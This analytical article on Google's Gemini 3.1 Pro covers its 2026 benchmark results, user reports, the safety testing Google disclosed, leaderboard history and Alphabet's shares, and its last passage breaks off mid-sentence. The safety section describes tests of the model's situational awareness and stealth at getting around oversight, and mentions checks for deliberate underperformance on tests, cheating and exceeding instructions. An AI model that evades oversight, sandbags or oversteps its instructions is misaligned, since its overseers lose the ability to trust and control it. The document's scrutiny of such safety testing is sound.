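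Google did worst in rankings based on people's preferences. Briefly's *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro, says it's better at complex problem-solving*, a digest of an Ars Technica article, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked seventh for coding on Arena (formerly LMArena) and that Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first for text. It adds that voters can favour answers that merely look convincing. This criticism is fair, but Google had advertised first place on Arena when it launched Gemini 3 Pro three months earlier.

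All these results were soon outdated. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 30 points on a newer and harder version of the index, against 53 for Google's September model.

### What users reported

Users praised Gemini 3.1 Pro most for visual design and difficult one-off problems. Several people Mowshowitz quoted were impressed by the animated graphics and user interfaces it creates by writing code. Another user found its transcription of a Scrabble board the best so far, with only two misplaced tiles. The results on VoxelBench, in which models build three-dimensional objects from blocks, lend some support to the praise of its visual work. Gemini had a rating of 1725, compared with 1531 for GPT-5.2 and 1492 for Opus 4.6. If the ratings follow the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer Gemini's work to GPT-5.2's about 75% of the time.

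Its position in mathematics was less clear. *Gemini Takes the Lead* credits Gemini with the best result on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems. But OpenAI's December model was well ahead on two other mathematics benchmarks listed by Epoch AI, scoring 74% to Gemini's 60% on one and 46% to 27% on the other.

The complaints were mostly about longer jobs. Aldo Cortesi spent five hours with the model in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding tool. He thought it called tools and followed instructions better than before, but was worse than Claude or Codex at both planning and writing code. Ben Schulz said it found bugs quickly but started coding when it should have asked for more context. Dominik Lukes thought it powerful on a single request but "too wilful and headlong" to trust with important agentic work. A user called typebulb compared it to "a genius who struggles with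 office work", reporting that it quickly solved a problem Opus 4.6 had struggled with, then made mistakes in code edits and ignored instructions.

Google's product page, by contrast, promises "exceptional instruction following". Cortesi's account suggests real improvement over earlier Gemini models, but hardly an exceptional result.

Petr Baudis reported empty replies and replies that repeated the word "Done" for thousands of tokens. These failures would be more serious for a company building a product on the model. A person in a chat can ask again after an empty reply, but a program that processes invoices overnight has to detect the failure and retry, or it will miss some invoices.

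Princeton HAL's *Provider*, a results page from a university project that tests AI agents, gives figures for reliability as well as accuracy. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and web searches, accuracy rose from 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. On customer-service tasks for an airline, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 82.1% and consistency from 0.74 to 0.81. The page covers only Google's models, so it can't show whether Claude or GPT was more consistent than Gemini.

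The Decoder reported that in its initial fact-checking tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro and far fewer than Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. The magazine didn't publish the statements or the number of trials, so readers can't check the result, but the test involved a task its staff actually wanted done.

### Why scores and user reports differed

One possible explanation is that Google had tuned the model to benchmarks. A model trained on material that closely resembles the tests would score well on them but disappoint people who used it for other tasks. It should also do worse on problems that couldn't have been in its training material. The evidence for this is mixed. Gemini led by more than five points on CritPt, whose physics problems are unpublished. But it completed far fewer grids than Opus 4.6 on the new puzzles in the PotARCin study,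 although it had been slightly ahead on the old public ones. Vals AI's Terminal-Bench result used the same tasks as Google's, so it confirms only that Google reported its score accurately.

Tuning can also be milder, with no training on test-like questions. VentureBeat's *Google Gemini 3.1 Pro first impressions* suggested that reinforcement learning produced much of the improvement. If so, it would have helped most with work a computer can check, such as contest programming, and less with teaching the model when to stop and ask the user a question. That would fit Schulz's complaint. But OpenAI and Anthropic also use reinforcement learning, so the method alone can't explain why users found their models better at long jobs.

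Weak software around the model is a more convincing explanation for some of the complaints. The Terminal-Bench results show that the same Gemini model can gain six to twelve points from a different harness. Cortesi said he hadn't tried the model in another company's coding tool, and that subscription prices encourage people to use each company's own. Typebulb complained about the reliability of Gemini CLI separately from the model. Eleanor Berger found the new model better at calling tools than earlier Gemini models, but it had taken her some time to complete a single agentic session without running into API errors and usage limits. The users of Claude and Codex were therefore comparing whole products, and Google's had problems that model scores don't measure.

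The model itself also had some difficulty with tools. Google's developer documentation lists a separate version of Gemini 3.1 Pro for developers who combine command-line access with their own tools. Google would have had little reason to offer it if the ordinary version had handled that combination well. But Gemini led Opus 4.6 by almost ten points on MCP Atlas, which requires a model to combine several tools, so it can't have been bad at using tools in general. The trouble seems to have been narrower, perhaps in choosing between tools or staying within the user's instructions.

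Gemini's 316-point deficit on GDPval-AA probably has little to do with Gemini CLI, because Artificial Analysis runs that test itself. Gemini CLI also doesn't explain the endless replies Baudis described, which came from the model.

The user reports could also be unrepresentative. Mowshowitz quoted fewer than 20 people, many of them programmers who already used Claude or Codex and had little reason to switch. One admitted he hadn't tried Gemini 3.1 Pro properly because he expected too little from it. Another saw no change from Gemini 3 Pro but wondered whether his questions had been too easy. These reports are weak evidence about the model's abilities, but they show how hard it was for Google to win users over with good scores.

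The complaints about long jobs deserve more weight because they match independent measurements. Gemini trailed on GDPval-AA and ranked seventh for coding on Arena, and Epoch AI had it behind Opus 4.6 on both of the software-engineering tests it listed. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis noted in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* that Google "has historically underperformed" with coding agents, and treated Carbon's second place in the coding-agent ranking as a notable improvement.

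## What Google tested and disclosed about safety

Google also tests whether its models could help someone cause severe harm or could escape their developers' control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets the rules for these tests. Version 3.0 was in force when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. Google reported the results in a little over two pages of the model's nine-page model card.

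### Critical levels, alert thresholds and the safety buffer

The framework covers five risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. For each area, Google looked for the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defined one or more critical capability levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm if nobody took protective measures.

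If a model reaches no critical level, Google considers its risk of severe harm acceptable under the framework and may release it. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google must prepare a safety case, an evidence-based argument that its protections have reduced the risk enough. An internal body must approve the case before release. The definitions of the levels leave room for judgement. For example, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps with major attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but Google gives no figure for "severe". Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

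Google may also release a model because a competitor's public model already has the same dangerous ability and weaker protections, so the release would add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but in a race each company could justify its next model by pointing to the others.

Google relies on alert thresholds instead of running the full set of tests on every version of a model. An alert threshold is a score set below a critical level to warn that a model may be near it. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, Google DeepMind calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level.

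That argument depends on how fast models improve. Let *A* be the alert threshold, *C* the critical level on the same scale, and *g* the largest gain between two rounds of tests. A model just below the threshold could have a successor that scores almost *A* + *g*, so the buffer works only if:

*C* − *A* ≥ *g*

Suppose the critical level is 80 points and the alert threshold is 60. A model that scores 59 passes. If its successor gains 10 points, it scores 69 at the next tests, still well below the critical level. If it gains 25, it scores 84, and Google could release it before anyone notices that it is above the critical level.

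Progress on a particular ability can be sudden. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, rose from 0.50% to 100% in eight months of 2026, partly because of a change in the harness. A buffer based on earlier models' scores would have been useless there. Google guards against such surprises by testing again when it detects a significant jump in capability, and it may test more often or lower the alert threshold if progress speeds up. Neither the framework nor the model card gives the interval between tests or the scores that count as thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether the buffer is wide enough.

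The argument also depends on the tests revealing everything a model can do. Google tries to ensure this by giving models suitable harnesses and other aids during testing. But an attacker with more time or a better harness could still get more out of a model than Google did.

### Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google ran a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it reached no critical level. It had reached one alert threshold, for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it. (Mowshowitz wrote that the model had reached several, but the model card lists only this one.)

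| Risk area | What the critical level requires | Alert threshold | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Giving attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add severe harm | Not reached | Accurate information, but gaps at critical stages |
| Cyberattacks | Giving enough help with major attacks to add severe harm | Reached | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro |
| Harmful manipulation | Systematically changing beliefs and behavior where the stakes are high | Not reached | Same peak effect as Gemini 3 Pro |
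| Machine-learning research | Speeding up AI progress substantially, or replacing any Google team that improves AI | Not reached | Average score of 1.27, up from 1.04 |
| Misalignment | Enough awareness and stealth that Google can't rule out a loss of human control | Not reached | More aware of its situation, but no stealthier |

The cyber result is the most important because the cyber safety buffer no longer applies. Once a model has passed the alert threshold, Google can't rely on the threshold to show that the next model will be safe, and has to estimate directly how close each one is to the critical level. Google ran additional cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and concluded that it was still below that level, but the model card gives no cyber scores, so readers can't tell how far below.

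Google ran these cyber tests with and without Deep Think, its slower reasoning mode. Deep Think did considerably worse once Google accounted for its higher running cost, and it showed no greater ability even when Google let it reason at length. Cost matters because the cyber assessment focuses on how much cheaper a model could make major attacks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*.

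For the other four areas, the model card gives results only for Deep Think. Google presumably treated it as the more capable version, so a safe result would cover the ordinary model too. The cyber tests show that more reasoning doesn't always help, which weakens that assumption.

In the manipulation tests, Google compared how much the model and a method without AI changed people's beliefs. The largest odds ratio was 3.6. At that ratio, if 20% of people changed their minds without AI, about 47% would after talking to the model. From a starting point of 5%, the figure would be about 16%. Google doesn't state the actual starting point, the topics or the number of participants, so the practical size of the effect is unknown. The result also concerns only beliefs, whereas the critical level requires changes in behavior as well.

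Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability to do machine-learning research with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which a score of 1 matches a human reference solution. The model averaged 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94. Google describes this as double the human score. The model's script does run twice as fast as the human's, but it saves only 23% more time (253 seconds compared with 206).

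A model can beat the human reference on average and still be below the alert threshold because the critical levels are much more demanding. One requires that AI has already substantially sped up progress in the field compared with the past. The other requires a model that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. Shortening a script's running time is a much narrower task, with a clear measure of success. The framework also lets Google base this alert threshold on the company's own rate of progress instead of test scores, so the score of 1.27 doesn't show how close the model was to the threshold.

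The misalignment tests cover situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out relevant facts about how its developers are running and supervising it, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved three awareness challenges almost every time, which no earlier model had managed consistently. It was unreliable on the other awareness challenges, and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. The critical level requires both abilities, which makes progress in awareness alone less worrying. But Google calls this part of the framework exploratory and has set no rule in it for when a risk is acceptable. Even a model that reached the critical level would not automatically face a stricter review.

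Google also ran routine tests of compliance with its content policies. The results differed from Gemini 3 Pro's by at most a third of a percentage point. Google said the new model "outperforms" the old one on safety and tone, but that overstates such small differences, particularly since Google says it expects these scores to vary. Mowshowitz more accurately called the results "a wash". Specialist teams outside the model's development group also tried by hand to provoke harmful replies and found about the same level of safety as before. The model met Google's launch requirements for child safety.

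### The dispute over Deep Think

When Google updated Deep Think on 12 February, it published benchmark scores but no safety results. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the system card (another name for a model card). He wrote that, given the jump in capabilities, it "seems nuts if they just didn't do one". He also objected to the incentives, because a company faces criticism for the risks it reports and may escape that criticism by reporting nothing.

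Google corrected its first statement on the matter, according to Mowshowitz, who doesn't quote the original. It then said that the increase in capability did not trigger the framework's requirements, but that it had run additional safety tests anyway and would soon share the results. The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card then included results for Deep Think.

The first part of that position is hard to defend given the framework's text. Google DeepMind promises a risk assessment when it first releases a new frontier model, and another for later versions with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google announced an ARC-AGI-2 score for the update that was nearly double Deep Think's score in November, which seems to be a material increase.

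The Deep Think update ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the case for relying on Gemini 3 Pro's assessment was much weaker than the product's name suggested. Google still had some grounds for relying on it, because it had described Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro, not a separate model, and the framework allows it to skip steps where an earlier assessment is still appropriate. Results on one set of puzzles are also weak evidence about weapons or hacking capabilities.

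The framework commits Google to assessing models but doesn't promise a public report. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that Google's protections don't address, Google aims to inform government authorities and says it may consider telling other organizations. If Google finished its tests before 12 February, it could have followed the framework without publishing the results. The model card dates the tests only to "February, 2026".

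Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics had missed the larger problem. A model's performance increasingly depends on how much computing power it uses while answering, and anyone can build software, called a harness, that makes an existing model reason for longer. Abilities well beyond Deep Think's were therefore already available to people willing to pay. Brown proposed that developers measure what a model can do with a very good harness and a given budget, such as $1,000. If they did this when a model was first released, a later product like Deep Think would add little except convenience.

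Mowshowitz replied that the argument was a reason for more testing, not less. If outsiders could already build something as good as Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way in November; if they couldn't, Deep Think needed its own tests. Convenience also matters, because much of the difficulty for a malicious user is working out how to spend $1,000 usefully on one question.

Both men assumed that the updated Deep Think was Gemini 3 Pro with better software. It turned out to use a new model, which weakens Brown's defence of this release but not his general proposal. He repeated the proposal in a later talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, calling for graphs of performance against computing power instead of single scores. Google's cyber tests partly followed this approach by taking Deep Think's cost into account, but Google published only its conclusion.

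### How much Google disclosed

Google had faced a similar dispute a year earlier, when it released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that it had tested the model and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it still had not published a card. Critics said the omission appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House in 2023, and British lawmakers later accused the company of a breach of trust, as Fortune (2025) reported in August. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

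By that standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro was an improvement, because its model card came out in the same month as the preview. Mowshowitz gave Google credit for running the tests and publishing a summary, calling this "way better than nothing". But he found a quick summary "rather unacceptable" for a model that was arguably the best in the world, and thought it set a very poor precedent.

The criticism of the missing detail is justified. The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card refers readers to the longer Gemini 3 Pro safety report for more on methods and protections. That report can explain how Google runs its tests, but it can't include results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was released three months later. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page still listed a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card also names no outside testers. One footnote, apparently reused from an older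 card, describes the tone test as a comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the table compares the model with Gemini 3 Pro.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic and OpenAI deserved praise for doing better, even if they had fallen short in some ways. OpenAI and Google differed most clearly in how they handled cybersecurity. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a high rating and delayed API access, while Google said Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its critical level and offered API access on the first day with its existing protections.

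The two classifications don't show that OpenAI's model was more dangerous, because each company defines its own levels. Gemini scored slightly higher on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, when both models used the same harness. Command-line skill isn't the same as hacking skill, but the result makes it plausible that the companies set different thresholds. A customer or regulator would need scores from the same cyber tests to compare the models, and Google published none.

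### What later reports added

Google updated the framework to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, adding what Google DeepMind calls tracked capability levels in some risk areas. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels trigger an assessment and proportionate protections once a risk becomes significant, but before a model reaches a critical level. Google also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against model theft by insiders and well-funded criminal or other non-state groups.

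The change addresses a weakness of the older version, which gave Google wide discretion over how to handle a model between the alert threshold and the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro was between the two in cybersecurity. The new levels still don't cover every area. In the report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's autumn model, they appear in the sections on CBRN weapons and loss of control but not the one on cybersecurity.

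Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, about ten times the length of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. It has seven pages on cybersecurity alone, a subject the older card covered in a few sentences. It also deals with several subjects missing from that card:

- independent outside testing for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation
- whether the model notices that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms
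- how well Google's protections withstand attempts to get around them
- whether the model cheats on tasks or goes beyond its instructions.

In February, Google's assessment of machine-learning research relied on a benchmark average of 1.27. Google later also examined its own research and found no significant acceleration of the whole process, although AI had begun to automate parts of it with people still involved. This finding is more useful than the benchmark average because it bears directly on the critical level for acceleration.

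## How long the lead lasted

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the sole leader on the Intelligence Index for 14 days, from 19 February 2026 until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March. The two models then tied for first until 23 April, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 moved three points ahead. Google's lead therefore lasted 14 days if a tie counts as ending it, or 63 days if only a clearly higher score does. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed ahead of other companies' standard models for longer on ARC-AGI-2, but it never had a clear lead in agentic coding.

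### The Intelligence Index: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

GPT-5.4 combined the coding ability of GPT-5.3-Codex with general reasoning and office work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. It cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* called the two models' results on the index a "virtual tie". MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*, a copy of the ranking from 7 June, lists Gemini at 57.2 and GPT-5.4 at 56.8. Both scores round to 57, so on these figures GPT-5.4 matched Gemini without passing it.

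Without tools, Gemini answered 44.4% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 39.8%. With tools, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead, 52.1% to 51.4%. According to a testimonial in OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5.4 also took first place from Gemini on APEX-Agents, a test of long professional tasks.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made it a three-way tie, though its unrounded score of 57.3 was a tenth of a point above Gemini's. GPT-5.5 then broke the tie with 60 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). The gap was much wider in office work, where GPT-5.5's GDPval-AA rating was about 470 points above Gemini's. Under the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer Gemini's work about 6% of the time.

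Gemini still had two advantages over these newer models. Running the whole index cost about $900 with Gemini, compared with $4,800 with Opus 4.7, which had the same score. Gemini was also less likely to guess when it didn't know a fact, giving a wrong answer 50% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic had a stronger model that spring, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. The public could not use a model of that class until Claude Fable 5 came out in June. If restricted models count, Google may have lost its share of first place before GPT-5.5 appeared.

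### ARC-AGI-2

GPT-5.4 scored 73.3% on ARC-AGI-2, 3.8 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The slower GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3%, so an OpenAI model passed Gemini 3.1 Pro after 14 days. But GPT-5.4 Pro cost $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, 15 times Gemini 3.1 Pro's prices. Google's Deep Think, a closer match for GPT-5.4 Pro, still scored slightly higher.

Claude Opus 4.7 also fell short of Gemini in April. Claude Fable 5 had passed it by June, so Gemini's lead among standard models lasted at most about four months. GPT-5.5 may have ended it sooner.

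### Agentic coding

When it was released, Gemini 3.1 Pro already trailed GPT-5.3-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's newest general model, widened the gap slightly, scoring 57.7% to Gemini's 54.2%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 scored 75.1%, below the 77.3% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.3-Codex a month earlier.

The best evidence that Gemini led in coding came from Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of command-line tasks that Artificial Analysis ran itself. Gemini scored 54% in February, slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 was in first place by 23 April, so Gemini's lead lasted no more than 63 days.

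### Who led the index from November 2025 to December 2026

The table combines Artificial Analysis's announcements with copies of its ranking from MEO Advisors, Aigazine's *Google's Gemini 3 hits 73 points*, and lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*. The January figures come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable.

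| From | Index version | Leader | Score | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Before 4.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 3 |
| December 2025 | Before 4.0 | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 73 | Tie |
| January 2026 | **4.0 (new)** | GPT-5.2 | 50 | 1 |
| 5 February | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 2 |
| 19 February | 4.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 4 |
| 5 March | 4.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, joined in April by Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | Tie |
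| 23 April | 4.0 | GPT-5.5 | 60 | 3 |
| By 31 May | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 1 |
| 10 June | 4.0; **4.1 (new)** from 16 June | Claude Fable 5 | 60 on version 4.1 | 4 |
| By 6 August | **4.1.1 (new)** | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | – |
| 1 September | 4.1.1; **4.2 (new)** from 4 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 on version 4.1.1 | 5 over OpenAI |
| By 27 October | **5.0 (new)** | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 1 |
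| 28 October | 5.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 1 |
| 9 November | **5.0.1 (new)** | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 5, then about 3 from 17 November |

Claude Fable 5 was unavailable when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, so the highest-scoring model customers could use was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56 points.

A new version can change the order of the models as well as their scores. Version 4.1 gave more weight to agentic work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 57 to 46. Its gap behind Claude Opus 4.8 grew from about four points to ten. Claude Fable 5.1 dropped even more. According to the scores Google DeepMind lists, it was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2 in September but eight points behind it on version 5.0.

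Artificial Analysis made these changes partly to stop companies from tuning their models to the tests. It doubled the weight of private test material to 40% in version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and raised it to 60% in version 5.0.

### Small leads and measurement error

Several of the leads in the table are too small to show that one model was better. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, has 70 tasks and makes up 15% of the current index. Solving one more of those tasks in every run adds about 0.2 points to a model's score, so solving five more adds about one point.

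Based on the task counts in Artificial Analysis's description of its methods, a leading model's score on the whole index has a margin of error of roughly two to three points either way. This rough estimate assumes the tasks are a random sample of those the testers might have chosen, and it leaves out one office-work test that uses Elo ratings. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model gets the same tasks. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon's one-point lead in October is well within the margin of error, while Claude Fable 5.2's initial five-point lead is probably outside it.

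Grading adds some uncertainty. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer AI model for checking some answers, most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points.

Version 4.0 had different tests, so these estimates are only a guide to the results from the spring. Gemini's four-point lead in February was probably real. The differences between Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 were at most half a point, too small to show which was best. GPT-5.5's three-point lead is borderline, though its much higher office-work rating supports it.

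On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini led GPT-5.4 by four or five puzzles out of 120, a gap that chance could easily produce. Claude Fable 5 later beat Gemini by 14 or 15 puzzles, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Why leads became short

At least twelve models held first place alone between 18 November 2025 and 9 November 2026, an average of about one new leader every 32 days. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent 63 days in first or joint first place, about twice that average.

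Most of the new leaders were updates to existing models. Anthropic took first place with Claude Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5.5. When the best models are only a few points apart, a small improvement can be enough to take the lead. Companies can also release updates quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days and gained four points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

Some gains come from a higher reasoning effort setting. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, scored one point more than Carbon at its new xhigh setting but only matched it at high (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The effect can be much larger across the full range of settings. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max, which cost ten times as much per task.

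Companies also hold finished models back. Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected cyber defenders, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (Levytam, 2026). A company with a stronger model in reserve can respond to a competitor's launch in days, without training anything new. This also makes a lead harder to date. Carbon, for example, took first place before the public could use it.

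### What became of Gemini 3.1 Pro

There is no sign that Gemini 3.1 Pro ever left preview. Artificial Analysis still called it "Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview" in November, when it used the model as one of three judges for office-work tasks.

Google had planned to replace Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Pro. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the new model would arrive in June, but it was still "coming soon" in September (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded several candidates because they didn't improve enough on its smaller Flash models. Flash models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can test different ideas at once.

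The Flash models overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 on 2 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), while Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 46 in June on a nearly identical version of the index. The Flash model was also much cheaper, at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output. But it ranked only tenth, and two days later Google ranked seventh among AI companies on the revised index. Google fell from first to seventh in little more than six months, mainly because its competitors kept releasing larger models while its own was late.

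Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on version 5.0 of the index, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points more and put Google back in first place on 28 October. Google held the lead for 12 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind's page for its Pro models now covers only the Gemini 4 series and mentions Gemini 3.1 Pro once, in a customer's comment that Argon was 14% more accurate.

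OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place with about 62 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place a day later, with 61. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app.

As in February, Google's main advantage was cost. Neon cost $6.44 per index task, while Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 and took about twice as long, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Google had also caught up in two areas where Gemini 3.1 Pro had been weak. Neon scored 59 on an index of coding agents, level with Fable 5.2's 58, at less than half the cost. It also had the highest rating for the presentation of office work.

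Google's table compares Neon with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol but leaves out the two models ranked above it, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The choice is defensible on price, since both omitted models cost $8 per million input tokens and Neon costs $3. But a reader who saw only that table would think Google was still first on the index.

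## Alphabet's share price and the business results behind it

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose about 4% on 20 February 2026, the day after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and several investor sites credited the model. The evidence for that is weak, because the US Supreme Court struck down President Trump's tariffs during the same trading session and Google had just announced an agreement with the Singapore company Sea Ltd. Alphabet's gain over the week was also unremarkable. Gemini has helped Alphabet's business in ways that are easier to document, but Alphabet doesn't report how much money the model brings in.

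### The shares from November to February

The evidence that Gemini 3 moved Alphabet's shares is stronger than the evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Markets wipe $250 billion off Nvidia as they digest Google's revenge* that by 25 November 2025, a week after Gemini 3's launch, Alphabet had gained 11% in five days and almost 19% in a month. Oracle lost more than 10% and the chipmaker AMD more than 13% in the same five days, and Nvidia was down nearly 4% since the launch. Investors associated all three companies with OpenAI. A general rise in technology shares would have lifted them too, so investors had probably shifted some of their hopes from OpenAI to Google. They may have been reacting to Google's chips as much as to the model, because Google trained Gemini 3 on its own chips, which was bad news for Nvidia and AMD whichever company had the best model.

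Alphabet's shares were also rising before Gemini 3 appeared. Its class A shares gained 65.3% in 2025 and 28.8% in the last three months of the year, according to the Investing.com article *Alphabet shares drop amid increasing AI fears* (2026). They were therefore up about 28% by the end of September. The article attributes the rise in the last quarter to Gemini and to the agreement with Apple over Siri, but the companies didn't announce that agreement until January, so only the expectation of it could have contributed. The shares also rose 8.3% in one day, one of their larger daily gains of 2025, after a court ruling eased fears of a forced break-up of the company, according to Barchart (2026).

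Alphabet's market value touched $4 trillion on 12 January 2026, the day of the Apple announcement. At about $330, the share price was roughly 5% higher than at the start of the year. The announcement may have caused the last small rise, but most of the value had built up during 2025.

On 4 February Alphabet reported better quarterly results than analysts had forecast, with revenue of $113.8 billion against an expected $111.1 billion. The shares still fell more than 3% in early trading the next day. Alphabet had said it would spend $175–185 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as data centres and chips). Analysts had expected $119.5 billion for 2026, and Alphabet had spent $91.4 billion in 2025. Even the low end of the new range exceeded the $164.7 billion in cash that Alphabet's operations had generated in 2025, so investors had reason to question how it would fund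 the difference.

Technology shares in general were falling. Investors were selling software companies whose products AI might replace, and on 12 February the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 1.6%, as Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. Alphabet sells AI, but it was exposed to these fears because software companies are also its customers. On the results call, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai whether software companies would be a terrible customer base if AI undermined their prices. Pichai replied that the successful ones were building Gemini into their products. By 19 February Alphabet's class A shares were about 12% below their February high.

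### The explanations for 20 February

Barchart credited the rise to Gemini 3.1 Pro and the agreement with Sea. In *Why is Alphabet stock soaring over 4% today?*, Kumar (2026) gave the same two reasons and added growing confidence in Google Cloud. In *Here's Why Alphabet Stock Rose 4% Today*, Estrada (2026) credited the model and the tariff ruling and wrote that both had come within the same trading day, but Google had released the model the day before. None of the three articles gives evidence that investors bought the shares because of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

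The timing of the rise in Alphabet's shares on Friday 20 February doesn't favour Gemini 3.1 Pro as the cause. Class C shares, which carry no votes but trade at almost the same price as class A, closed at $303.56 on 19 February and opened at $304.81 the next morning, according to The Motley Fool's *Alphabet (NASDAQ: GOOG) Share Price and News* (2026). Investors had had an evening to read Google's announcement and the first test results, and the price had risen by 0.4%. Nearly nine tenths of the day's gain came after the market opened. Some investors may have needed longer to judge the model, but a cause that arose on Friday would fit this pattern better.

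The court ruling came during Friday's session. It had a mild effect on the overall market, and Fortune (2026) reported that many on Wall Street had probably expected it. It could have mattered more to Alphabet than to the average company. Retailers, many of which sell imported goods, had contributed most to the growth of Google's search advertising in the previous quarter, and lower tariffs would leave them more money for advertisements.

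The Sea agreement looks too small to explain much of the movement in Alphabet's share price. Sea owns Shopee, which had 52% of online shopping in Southeast Asia in 2024. Google agreed to help Sea build AI tools, the best-known of which was a prototype agent that shops for customers.

### The abnormal return

An abnormal return is the part of a share's daily move that the movement of the whole market does not explain. In its simplest form, it is the share's return minus the market's:

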